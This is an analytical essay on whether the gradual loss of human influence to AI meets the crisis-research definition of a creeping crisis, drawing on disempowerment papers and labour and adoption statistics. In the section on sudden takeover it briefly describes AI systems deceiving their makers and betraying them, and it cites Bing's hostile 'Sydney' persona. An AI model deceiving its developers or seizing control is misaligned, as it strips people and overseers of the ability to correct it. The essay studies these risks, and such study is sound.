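# Is the gradual loss of human control to AI a creeping crisis?

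## What a creeping crisis is and what gradual loss of control would look like

In crisis management research, a creeping crisis is a threat that builds up slowly and in full view, breaks out now and then in smaller incidents, and never gets a response that matches its size. Climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria are standard examples. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace them in one role after another, without any AI system needing to seize power. The two look alike because both are slow, scattered and easy to put off dealing with, but it is less clear whether gradual disempowerment meets the full definition of a creeping crisis.

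Whether the gradual loss of human control to AI is a creeping crisis matters because the label comes with advice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defined the term. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, their 2021 volume of case studies, urged leaders to build teams that search for signals of such crises, to keep the public's attention on them, and to obtain legal powers for quick and massive intervention. The three researchers also admit that some creeping crises simply go away, and they warn that a government that takes drastic measures while the damage is still uncertain can quickly lose public trust. A government that applied the label to AI would be adopting remedies that researchers developed by studying pandemics, migration and earthquakes, and it would be accepting responsibility for the problem.

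### The five parts of the definition

Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis by five features.

1. It threatens widely shared societal values or life-sustaining systems. The authors have in mind core values, democratic institutions, critical infrastructure, the environment and people's well-being, so a threat can qualify without endangering anybody's life.
2. It evolves over time and space. It has no clear beginning or end, it may stall or go into reverse, and it can jump from one country or one system to another. In one of their examples a drought in Syria sets off an immigration crisis in Europe.
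3. Precursor events foreshadow it. These are smaller incidents that spring from the same underlying cause. In the Dutch province of Groningen, gas extraction caused minor tremors for years before the government mounted a national response.
4. Political and public attention to it varies. In the United States people were dying of AIDS for years before the Reagan administration began to treat the disease as a full-blown health crisis, and that happened only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.
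5. Authorities do too little about it. They may ignore the threat, or they may deal with a symptom and leave the cause alone.

The fifth feature, as worded in the article, is that authorities address the threat "impartially or insufficiently", and Boin and colleagues repeat the phrase when they restate the definition in their book. "Impartially" must be a slip for "partially", since neither text criticises authorities for being too fair, and the same chapter of the book elsewhere refers to "the partial or insufficient response to the threat". The feature therefore covers authorities who deal with only part of the threat or with all of it too weakly. Even with this correction, the definition gives no measure of sufficiency. How much response is enough depends on how grave the threat is, so people who think the danger is small will also think the response is adequate.

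The case studies mostly suggest that precursor events do not help those who are trying to raise the alarm. A small incident is usually manageable, and once officials have managed it, people stop paying attention. Boin and colleagues compare this with a near miss at a busy airport, where investigators find the inattentive controller and everybody moves on, but the airport still has too many planes. Societies also tend to rely on whatever produces the threat. Gas from Groningen brought the Dutch government large revenues. Many poor people depend on cheap antibiotics because they cannot afford clean water, and they will not give up a medicine that keeps them healthy today to avert a danger decades away. So a society can know a great deal about a creeping crisis and still choose to treat only its occasional outbreaks.

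### Threat and attention

Boin and colleagues see two variables, development and attention, behind the five features. Development is the build-up of potential damage during what crisis researchers call the incubation period. Its pace can change, and it may pass a tipping point, where gradual change gives way to sudden escalation. Attention also has tipping points, and it rises and falls separately among experts, journalists, citizens and politicians. The two variables need not move together. For example, a modest remedy may slow the threat for a while, politicians may turn to something more urgent, and the build-up may then resume unnoticed.

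The two variables come from combining two older ideas of what a crisis is. Uriel Rosenthal and fellow crisis scholars had defined a crisis as a situation in which political and administrative elites perceive a threat to core values or life-sustaining systems, and feel that they must deal with it urgently and under deep uncertainty. On this subjective view, a crisis exists only if people perceive it. Researchers on disasters and infrastructure mostly hold the objective view, on which a hurricane or a flood is a crisis whatever anyone thinks about it, and they study it by measuring its effects. Neither view is much use alone for a creeping threat. On the subjective view, Covid-19 was not a crisis in the countries that ignored it at the start of 2020, so a researcher would have had nothing to study until it was too late. The objective view lets a researcher chart the infections but cannot explain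 why governments that could read the same chart did so little.

Boin and colleagues write that a creeping crisis is an unrecognised crisis, but also that a society may collectively recognise one and ignore it. Both statements can be true only if recognition can mean either knowing that a problem exists or, more strongly, demanding that somebody act on it now. A creeping crisis can be widely known, but by definition it lacks that demand for immediate action.

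Boin and colleagues also distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty, inequality and congested roads, because they consider a creeping crisis to be new, surrounded by uncertainty and able to mobilise an entire society. Yet the preface to their own book lists growing inequality among the threats that governments fail to treat as crises. The distinction is evidently not sharp, and a gradual loss of human influence to AI could fall on either side of it, depending on how new one considers the loss to be.

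The 2020 article reprints a grid that Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin drew up in 2001. The grid sorts crises, including creeping ones, by how fast they begin and how fast they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning crisis | Long-shadow crisis |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic crisis | Slow-burning (creeping) crisis |

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the classic example of a fast-burning crisis. A long-shadow crisis breaks suddenly and then drags on, while a cathartic crisis builds for a long time and ends quickly. In 2020 Boin and colleagues treated "slow-burning" and "creeping" as the same thing. By 2021 they described the two as similar but not identical, because a creeping crisis may never be detected, and what looks like its hot phase may only precede a hotter one.

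### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest statement of the claim that people could lose control of their societies in a comparably slow way. The six researchers come from AI safety, machine learning and forecasting, and they published a further version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. An aligned society in this sense need not be just. Their argument has six claims.

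1. Economies, governments and other large social systems at present produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these influences weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
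4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest. Economic power, for instance, buys influence over regulation, and favourable regulation brings more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and in step with one another, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe and expect it to be effectively irreversible.

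Few people would dispute that markets and governments serve human wants imperfectly, or that money influences politics. The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims, which are that institutions stay friendly to people in large part because they depend on them, and that AI could remove this dependence. In this argument, people would let the dependence end because of competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight will fall behind a firm that lets AI make faster decisions. A government that keeps people in its defence and administration may likewise fear falling behind its rivals. Expectations alone can also push in this direction, because workers and employers who believe that AI will soon do a job have less reason to invest in the skills for it, which leaves fewer people who could replace the AI.

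### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit control" to mean the things people do to steer a system, such as strikes, boycotts and choosing an employer in the economy, or elections and public consultations in politics. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, cultures and states to serve people because they cannot run without people, whether or not anyone intends it. They think implicit alignment is the more important of the two, and that it is harder to notice because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

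Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring it to the customer mostly out of self-interest, because the customer has money, earned mainly by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product in the United States, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

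On culture, the paper draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats beliefs and practices as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined the community holding it tended to vanish too, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that create, select and pass on cultural material would weaken that limit. The paper treats "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early sign of this. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models will now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. The example is modest, and it was still people who found Sydney interesting enough to share.

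States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on external income such as oil revenue, are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when this need weakens. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s that these governments become more independent of their citizens, because people who pay no taxes take less part in politics and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to become more independent of its citizens too.

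*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the comparison with rentier states, to argue for taxing AI early, but overstates it. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the mistake obscures the more interesting possibility that citizens of a rentier state can live comfortably and still have very little say. Norway was an established democracy when it found its major oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that oil money may hinder new representation more than it destroys existing representation. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government never stopped needing them. No existing country shows what a state would do if it didn't need its citizens at all, which is the case the hypothesis concerns.

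One system could protect people from the others. If wages collapse, for example, the state can tax AI companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state and have lost their economic influence over it, just as it needs them less. *Gradual Disempowerment: Shell Games and Flinches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, compares this kind of reply to the fairground trick in which the ball is always under another cup. Each reply is reasonable (states can regulate economies, culture can influence states), but the same declining reliance on people weakens all of the systems at once. This is a good argument against taking the other systems for granted, but it does not show that redistribution must fail. A government with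 secure elections could keep paying, though it is disputed how well elections would hold up without implicit alignment behind them.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or basic freedom. They describe both outcomes for each of the three systems.

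| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live well on capital income, redistribution or a basic income, while markets turn towards AI-driven activity | AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| **Culture** | Human art and custom flourish at the margins, while AI makes and selects most of what people read and watch | People can neither follow nor influence the surrounding culture, which may manipulate them |
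| **State** | Elections continue and services improve, while AI systems advise on, draft and carry out most policy | The state pursues its own survival and treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

People living through what the middle column describes would find it hard to recognise. Economic growth would be strong, crime might fall, and tax revenue might rise. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, although their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Owning capital might not protect people's power, even though shareholders would profit from automation. The paper cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

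Relative disempowerment is also hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a possible endpoint beside extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous in it. It rates human agency from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence, and treats the chance that a loss is permanent as a separate quantity. This separation is useful because a society might have little influence over its AI systems in a given year and still have realistic means of regaining it. The paper acknowledges that the rating depends on a judgement about which forms of influence matter. The scale also does not measure how influence is spread among people, so a society in which a handful of executives direct all the machines might score well.

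### The contrast with sudden takeover

Most discussion of AI risk has concerned a sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly gain the upper hand over the people and institutions that might have stopped them. This would happen through a jump in the systems' capabilities or a coordinated betrayal, possibly after a period in which they deceive their makers. Gradual disempowerment needs neither a jump nor a betrayal. Every AI system involved could do what its owner asked, and the loss would come from the sum of many sensible decisions to use it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that methods for making individual AI systems obey their designers, the main defence against a takeover, would not be sufficient here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, accordingly lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and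 as the work of many agents. It adds that regulators would have to intervene late, in how society absorbs the technology, because the hazard at the start of the chain is capable AI, which most people want. The slow scenarios also differ. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, slow erosion ends in a triggering event and a collapse, whereas the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues needs no such event. On 't Hart and Boin's grid, a takeover would have a fast onset and gradual disempowerment a slow one. The grid's columns, which concern closure, fit both less well, because closure there means that somebody has brought the crisis under control, and in the worst version of either scenario nobody could do so.

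## Stating the threat and setting the rules of the test

People who warn of a gradual loss of control to AI have two different dangers in mind. In version A, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In version B, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions keep working, perhaps better than before, but stop answering to people.

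Evidence for one version is often poor evidence for the other. If criminals repeatedly used AI to break into hospital computers, that would support version A, because every attack causes financial losses and damages trust. It would be weak evidence for version B, because no doctor or manager would have handed a decision to a machine. If a finance ministry let AI write its budget and people were generally satisfied, that would support version B but would not worry someone who believes version A. So a tester has to choose a version before collecting evidence.

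### Smaller harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed version A as an alternative to the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system does the damage in one decisive event. She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a large system affect one another. In her account, a local failure spreads to connected parts, which amplify it, and repeated failures leave the whole system less able to correct itself. Society may partly recover several times, but it becomes more fragile overall, and past some threshold a small disturbance is enough to cause a collapse. She compares this process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

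She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for the harms that build up:

- Manipulation: AI assistants fit propaganda to each person, and deepfakes are so common that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
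- Surveillance and erosion of trust: people censor themselves because they assume that somebody is watching.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: breaches of privacy are routine, and AI systems single people out for scrutiny without having to account for it.

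Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to help restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The figures in this story are assumptions, not forecasts. Kasirzadeh answers two objections to it. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that a shock can spread quickly, not that a connected world cannot recover, and most economies did recover.

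The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic and helps researchers see what to monitor. This reply is less convincing, because she does not say where the critical thresholds lie and leaves the early warning signs as an open question. Until somebody finds the thresholds, version A is compatible with any amount of harm short of collapse, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

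### The polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025) uses the idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* to connect the two versions, arguing that AI will plausibly cause several distinct harms, that these will make one another worse, and that the combination could be catastrophic.

His main mechanism, which is close to Kasirzadeh's, is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with all the others. He gives four examples. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities feel the harms less, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

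However, one of the outcomes he describes, which he calls systemic control loss, is version B. In it, groups hand more and more tasks to AI because those that refuse fall behind, until AI makes the central decisions. He cites Kulveit and colleagues here. His other two outcomes are an extreme concentration of power and an AI takeover, which would be easier in a society already in disorder.

So Bales starts with the mechanism of version A and can end in version B. The link between the two is weaker than it looks, because competition drives the delegation in his account and would do so even without cyberattacks or disinformation. These earlier harms matter because they leave people less able to notice and reverse the loss of control. A wave of disinformation is therefore evidence about whether people could stop gradual disempowerment, but not evidence that it is happening.

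Bales also deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence more than attack, because he wants to examine the cases that go badly. He claims only that these cases are plausible enough to deserve study. His argument is a reason to run a test, but it does not show how likely the outcome is.

Version B is the one to test. In version A society collapses, but people may hold every important office until then, so testing it would not settle whether they are losing control to AI. Version A also has an unfair advantage that version B lacks, because Kasirzadeh built it out of slow accumulation, smaller incidents and a final shock, which match much of the definition of a creeping crisis.

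### Is human influence a widely shared value?

The first criterion is that the threat endangers widely shared values or life-sustaining systems. Absolute disempowerment plainly would, since people would be unable to secure food or basic freedom, which nearly everybody values. But this is a forecast about the end of the process. If the threat meets the criterion only because of that forecast, the whole test depends on the claim that a comfortable loss of influence will eventually turn into destitution, which no evidence from 2025 or 2026 can establish. Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, is the harder and more useful case to test.

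One can reasonably argue that relative disempowerment threatens nothing. People usually hand a task to AI because they get something they want, such as cheaper advice or more free time. If they then live well, they have traded some influence for things they valued more. On this view, influence is only a means to a good life, so people who already live well lose little without it.

Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a culture in which AI makes most of the content is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and they object mainly that people would be less able to correct it if it became harmful. They are firmer about the economy. They say the loss would be enormous even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. Bales similarly counts it as a catastrophe if humanity survives in tolerable conditions but misses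 a much better future. Humanity's long-term potential is a serious philosophical concern, but it is hardly what crisis researchers mean by a widely shared value.

Each delegation is voluntary, but that does not settle the question either way. Boin and colleagues count big data, cars and cheap antibiotics among the things that people value although they feed a creeping crisis. A patient who takes an antibiotic agrees to the treatment but not to the spread of resistant bacteria. Similarly, a firm that automates its accounts has not agreed to an economy where nobody needs accountants or has to listen to them. The parallel is incomplete, because no patient wants resistant bacteria, whereas some people might be content with less influence.

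A better reply is that influence works as insurance. People may be happy with an AI-run public service while it works well, and need the power to vote out its managers only when it turns bad. Present prosperity is no evidence that they will never need that power. This reply assumes that things could go wrong, but few people would accept a government they could not remove on the promise that it would always govern well.

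Opinion surveys could show how widely people share this value, but only if they ask what people would give up to keep a person in charge, such as lower prices, faster medical decisions or higher economic growth. Most respondents will probably agree that humans should stay in control of AI when the question mentions no trade-offs. Surveys would also have to ask separately about courts, armies, workplaces and entertainment, since someone who insists on a human judge may not care whether a person wrote the background music in a shop.

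Losing political influence to AI meets the criterion because the definition covers threats to democratic institutions. If elections continued but elected politicians could no longer change what AI systems did, a democratic institution would be failing, however well people lived. Whether losing economic and cultural influence in a prosperous society also meets the criterion depends on how many people value that influence for itself, which is unclear. A threat to one shared value is enough, so the gradual loss of control meets the criterion overall, but narrowly. Evidence about automated offices or AI-made films therefore matters most where these changes also affect people's political say.

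### Rules that allow a no

A loose test would do harm, because calling something a crisis can change policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the British government shifted its approach to governing AI in response to alarm about existential threats, which followed the release of well-known generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023. That alarm was a sudden burst of attention, almost the opposite of a creeping crisis. Crisis researchers do not seem to have applied the creeping-crisis label to AI as a whole, so there is no accepted way of doing it. The rules below therefore set out in advance what would count for and against the label.

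| Criterion | Pass | Fail | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolves over time and space | Human influence falls for years, in several countries and in at least two of the three systems (economy, culture, state) | Influence holds steady or grows, or it falls in one place only | AI use spreads, but nobody can show that people have less influence |
| Precursor events | Incidents happen because people handed a role to AI and could not easily understand, contest or undo the result | The incidents have other causes, such as ordinary crime | The incidents would be just as likely if people were keeping control |
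| Varying attention | Attention to the loss of influence rises and falls, or differs sharply between experts, public and politicians | Attention stays level, or becomes a lasting demand for immediate action | Nobody can separate this worry from other worries about AI |
| Insufficient response | No authority is responsible for the underlying cause, or measures miss their own stated aims | A responsible authority acts on the cause, and influence stops falling | The measures are too new to judge |

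If gradual disempowerment clearly fails any part of the definition, it is not a creeping crisis, because the definition requires every part. If it fails none but some remain undetermined, the verdict stays open, however worrying the subject is. The cut-offs, such as two systems out of three, are a matter of judgement, but fixing them beforehand makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results.

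The rule on time and space will be the hardest to apply. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including the share of economic output that comes from AI, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They also say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A surgeon who uses AI to read scans may have more control over the outcome than before, so a rise in the use of AI is not enough for a pass.

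The attention criterion has the opposite weakness, because almost anything can pass it. Boin and colleagues cite a 1972 article by the economist Anthony Downs for the view that public attention to a problem tends to be short-lived. Passing is therefore weak evidence for the label, although failing would still be informative. The definition includes no measure of whether a response is sufficient, so the rule on the response tests whether anybody is responsible for the cause and whether the measures achieve what they were intended to.

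### A creeping crisis or a chronic problem?

Gradual disempowerment could satisfy all these rules and still be a chronic problem like poverty or congested roads, without the novelty and uncertainty that Boin and colleagues expect of a creeping crisis. In their 2021 book, they add that research on "wicked" problems, meaning those that resist every solution, assumes people already agree that the problem exists, which they do not in a creeping crisis.

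Much human powerlessness is chronic in this sense. People struggled with unresponsive bureaucracies and rich lobbyists long before AI. Bales concedes that governments already rely on crude measures such as gross domestic product, and that narrow groups already direct large resources towards their own interests. The new element is that AI would replace the people who now run things, which is partly why he expects it to make these problems worse. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI might also do the tasks they move to.

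A further rule is that a loss of influence counts only if it comes from AI taking over what people used to do, and only to the extent that it exceeds the earlier trend. If older trends explain the whole decline, gradual disempowerment is a new name for a chronic problem, and the answer should be no.

### Trying the rules on known cases

Antibiotic resistance and the mass collection of personal data both have chapters in the 2021 book and appear in the 2020 article's list of examples. If the rules rejected them, either the rules would be too strict or the researchers' examples would be doubtful.

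Antibiotic resistance passes almost every part of the test. Resistant infections directly cause more than a million deaths a year, by the usual estimates. Boin and colleagues trace the problem to improper prescriptions in rich countries, the use of antibiotics as a cure-all in poorer ones, and the mutation of the bacteria themselves. Hospital outbreaks of resistant bacteria are precursor events in the strict sense, because they come from the same process that would make common infections untreatable. Attention has come and gone, with special meetings of the United Nations General Assembly in 2016 and 2024. The response is also insufficient by its own standards, since resistance has kept rising after the World Health Organization adopted a global action plan in 2015.

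The novelty criterion is hard to apply to antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, so the problem is about as old as the medicine. If "new" meant recent, the test would reject the clearest example of a creeping crisis. The novelty must therefore lie in the expected harm, which here is a return to a time when doctors could not treat ordinary infections. Likewise, early warnings about automation, some of them over a century old, do not by themselves make the loss of control to AI a chronic problem.

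Congested roads should fail the test, because a test that counted them as a creeping crisis would count nearly everything. They do fail, even though congestion spreads over time and space and authorities have never solved it, because drivers already know what a worse traffic jam is like and hardly anybody disputes that the problem exists.

Personal data is a less clear case. Boin and colleagues describe companies and governments gradually accumulating it, helped by smart devices, weak regulation and people's wish for convenience. Privacy is a shared value even though people give it up daily, and attention has jumped with each scandal, such as Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, which became widely known in 2018. But one episode on the researchers' list, the hacking of AI controls in cars, would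 need further argument to meet the precursor rule, because a hacker can take over a badly secured car whether or not its manufacturer has collected data about the driver.

The response to data collection is harder still to judge. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, obliges firms to collect no more personal data than they need, and regulators can fine them up to 4 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. So Europe has responsible authorities with real powers, but it is unclear whether they have slowed the accumulation of data. Few people would say that they have, but there is no agreed measure of how much personal data firms hold. Under the rules the European response is therefore undetermined, a stricter result than the book's.

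Delegating decisions to AI is much more like the data case than the antibiotic case. People hand over decisions, as they hand over data, because it is convenient, and the harm is a loss of control that can't be measured in a laboratory. A lack of measurements is therefore the most likely obstacle to a clear verdict on AI.

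## Whether human influence is eroding slowly and in many places at once

The rule on time and space requires human influence to have fallen for years, in several countries and in at least two of the three systems (economy, culture, state). Nobody measures human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways of estimating it, but admit that many social systems have no outside reference point to show how well they serve people. Statistics on pay, jobs, music and taxes do bear on the mechanisms by which they expect AI to displace people. Some of these figures have changed a good deal since 2024, though it is often unclear whether AI caused the changes, or whether the figures are much of a guide to human influence.

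### Competition and the workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards AI because they can expand its use cheaply and quickly. An accountant needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas a firm can run a hundred more copies of an AI system as soon as it pays for the computing power. The law adds to AI's cost advantage, because employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but owe almost nothing comparable for software.

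If firms are replacing people for these reasons, labour's share of income should be falling from the roughly 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues take as normal for the US economy. The most closely watched official series, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), measures the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. Its headline figure is narrower than theirs because it covers only the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government.

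| Period | Labour share, US nonfarm business sector |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| 2001 | over 64% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (preliminary) | 53.0% |

The figures for 1960 and early 2026 come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The 2001 figure comes from the economist Ray Perryman's column for Texas Border Business, *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*. The second-quarter figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. For the third quarter, The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 53.0 per cent and calls it the lowest since the series began in 1947. That can be right only if the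 Bureau has since raised its second-quarter figure, so a change of a few tenths of a point should not be given much weight.

Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60 per cent covers the whole economy, so the table does not show a fall from it. By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of the country's total income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The outlet adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. The measures differ in level, but both are at or near record lows.

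Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Workers' share of income in the US nonfarm business sector was above 64 per cent in 2001 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so the largest drop ended more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and globalisation, among other forces. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. The global labour share has also declined. The International Labour Organization reported in 2024 that it fell by 0.6 of a percentage point between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat.

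Only a decline beyond the earlier trend counts, so the recent figures matter most. The share fell by a little over 0.4 points a year on average from 2001 to the end of 2025, and by 0.8 points in the first three quarters of 2026. The recent decline is faster, but the earlier one also came in bursts, mainly after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. Perryman calls the fall since the start of 2025 precipitous and thinks technology has contributed to the long decline, though he mostly describes AI as a future pressure.

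He also points out that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and that computers wear out quickly. A boom in data centres could therefore lower workers' share of that income even if no worker lost a job to AI.

The labour share has moved in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues predict, but it would probably have done so anyway. It is also still far from the level their argument relies on, which is a share that tends towards zero. Workers receive more than half of business output, so the economy still depends on them heavily.

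### Firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). These figures are better evidence of the spread of AI than the labour share, because they concern only AI.

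The survey is weak evidence about influence, however. It counts a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to draft a notice as a user, along with a lender whose software rejects loan applications without a person reading them, though only the lender has given up a decision. Because the survey counts firms, most of which are small, it is also a poor measure of how much of the economy's work AI does.

Two measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, AI's share of major corporate decisions and its unsupervised spending, would distinguish the bakery from the lender, but no statistical office seems to publish either. They wrote that firms had so far handed over only a small number of choices to automated systems, in trading, logistics and product recommendation, and that people still made most economic decisions. The Census figures would look much the same whether that is still true or stopped being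 true last year.

### Beginners' jobs

People can also lose economic influence before AI can do their work, if they and their employers stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The expectation helps to cause the loss of influence, even if people overestimated the technology.

The nearest indicator is employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI, since most people learn a trade in their first job. In the August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They also concluded that there was no widespread displacement of workers.

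The cause of the gap is disputed. One possible cause is the rise in interest rates, which led technology companies to cut back after hiring heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap. Beginners suffer most when firms stop hiring, and software development, an occupation exposed to AI, is a large part of that industry. If the hiring slowdown explains the gap, it should close when hiring recovers, but if AI explains it, it should persist and be widest in the firms that have adopted AI most thoroughly.

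Even if AI caused the hiring gap, that would not prove anticipatory disinvestment. Firms might be hiring fewer beginners because AI already does their tasks, which is ordinary automation. Declines in training budgets, apprenticeships and the number of students choosing a field would be more direct evidence, especially in occupations that AI cannot yet do well.

### Research on AI itself

Kulveit and colleagues would like similar measures for narrower but important systems such as research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published one for its own research in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision.

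This indicator has risen faster than any other, but it is also among the least independent. Anthropic defined the categories, measured its own staff's work and used its own models to make the ratings. It also sells Claude, which gives it a commercial reason to present the model as capable. People at Anthropic still decide what to research, so the figure shows that they have delegated a great deal of labour, but not that they have lost the ability to change course.

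The figure is still relevant to where a creeping crisis might begin. Boin and colleagues observe that such crises can start far from the systems they later threaten, unnoticed by the people who manage those systems. A few AI companies employ a tiny part of the workforce, so a rapid change in how they work would hardly register in national statistics on pay or employment. But their work determines what other organisations can later delegate to AI. If fewer people at these companies understood how the next models are built, the effects would reach courts and ministries where nobody knew about the change.

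### Culture and the pull of the crowd

In culture, Kulveit and colleagues note that affection, patience and understanding are scarce, and that AI can imitate them at any hour. It can also be a tutor or therapist for people who could not otherwise afford one. As more people use AI for conversation, news and entertainment, those who stay out will miss out on more, because others' jokes, references and social plans will increasingly pass through it. Kulveit and colleagues call these network effects, and imagine that some parts of culture might eventually be inaccessible without AI, much as most people today cannot deal with a court without a lawyer. They also argue that societies, which took decades to learn to distrust spam and online propaganda, will have less time to develop similar defences against AI, which they call cultural antibodies.

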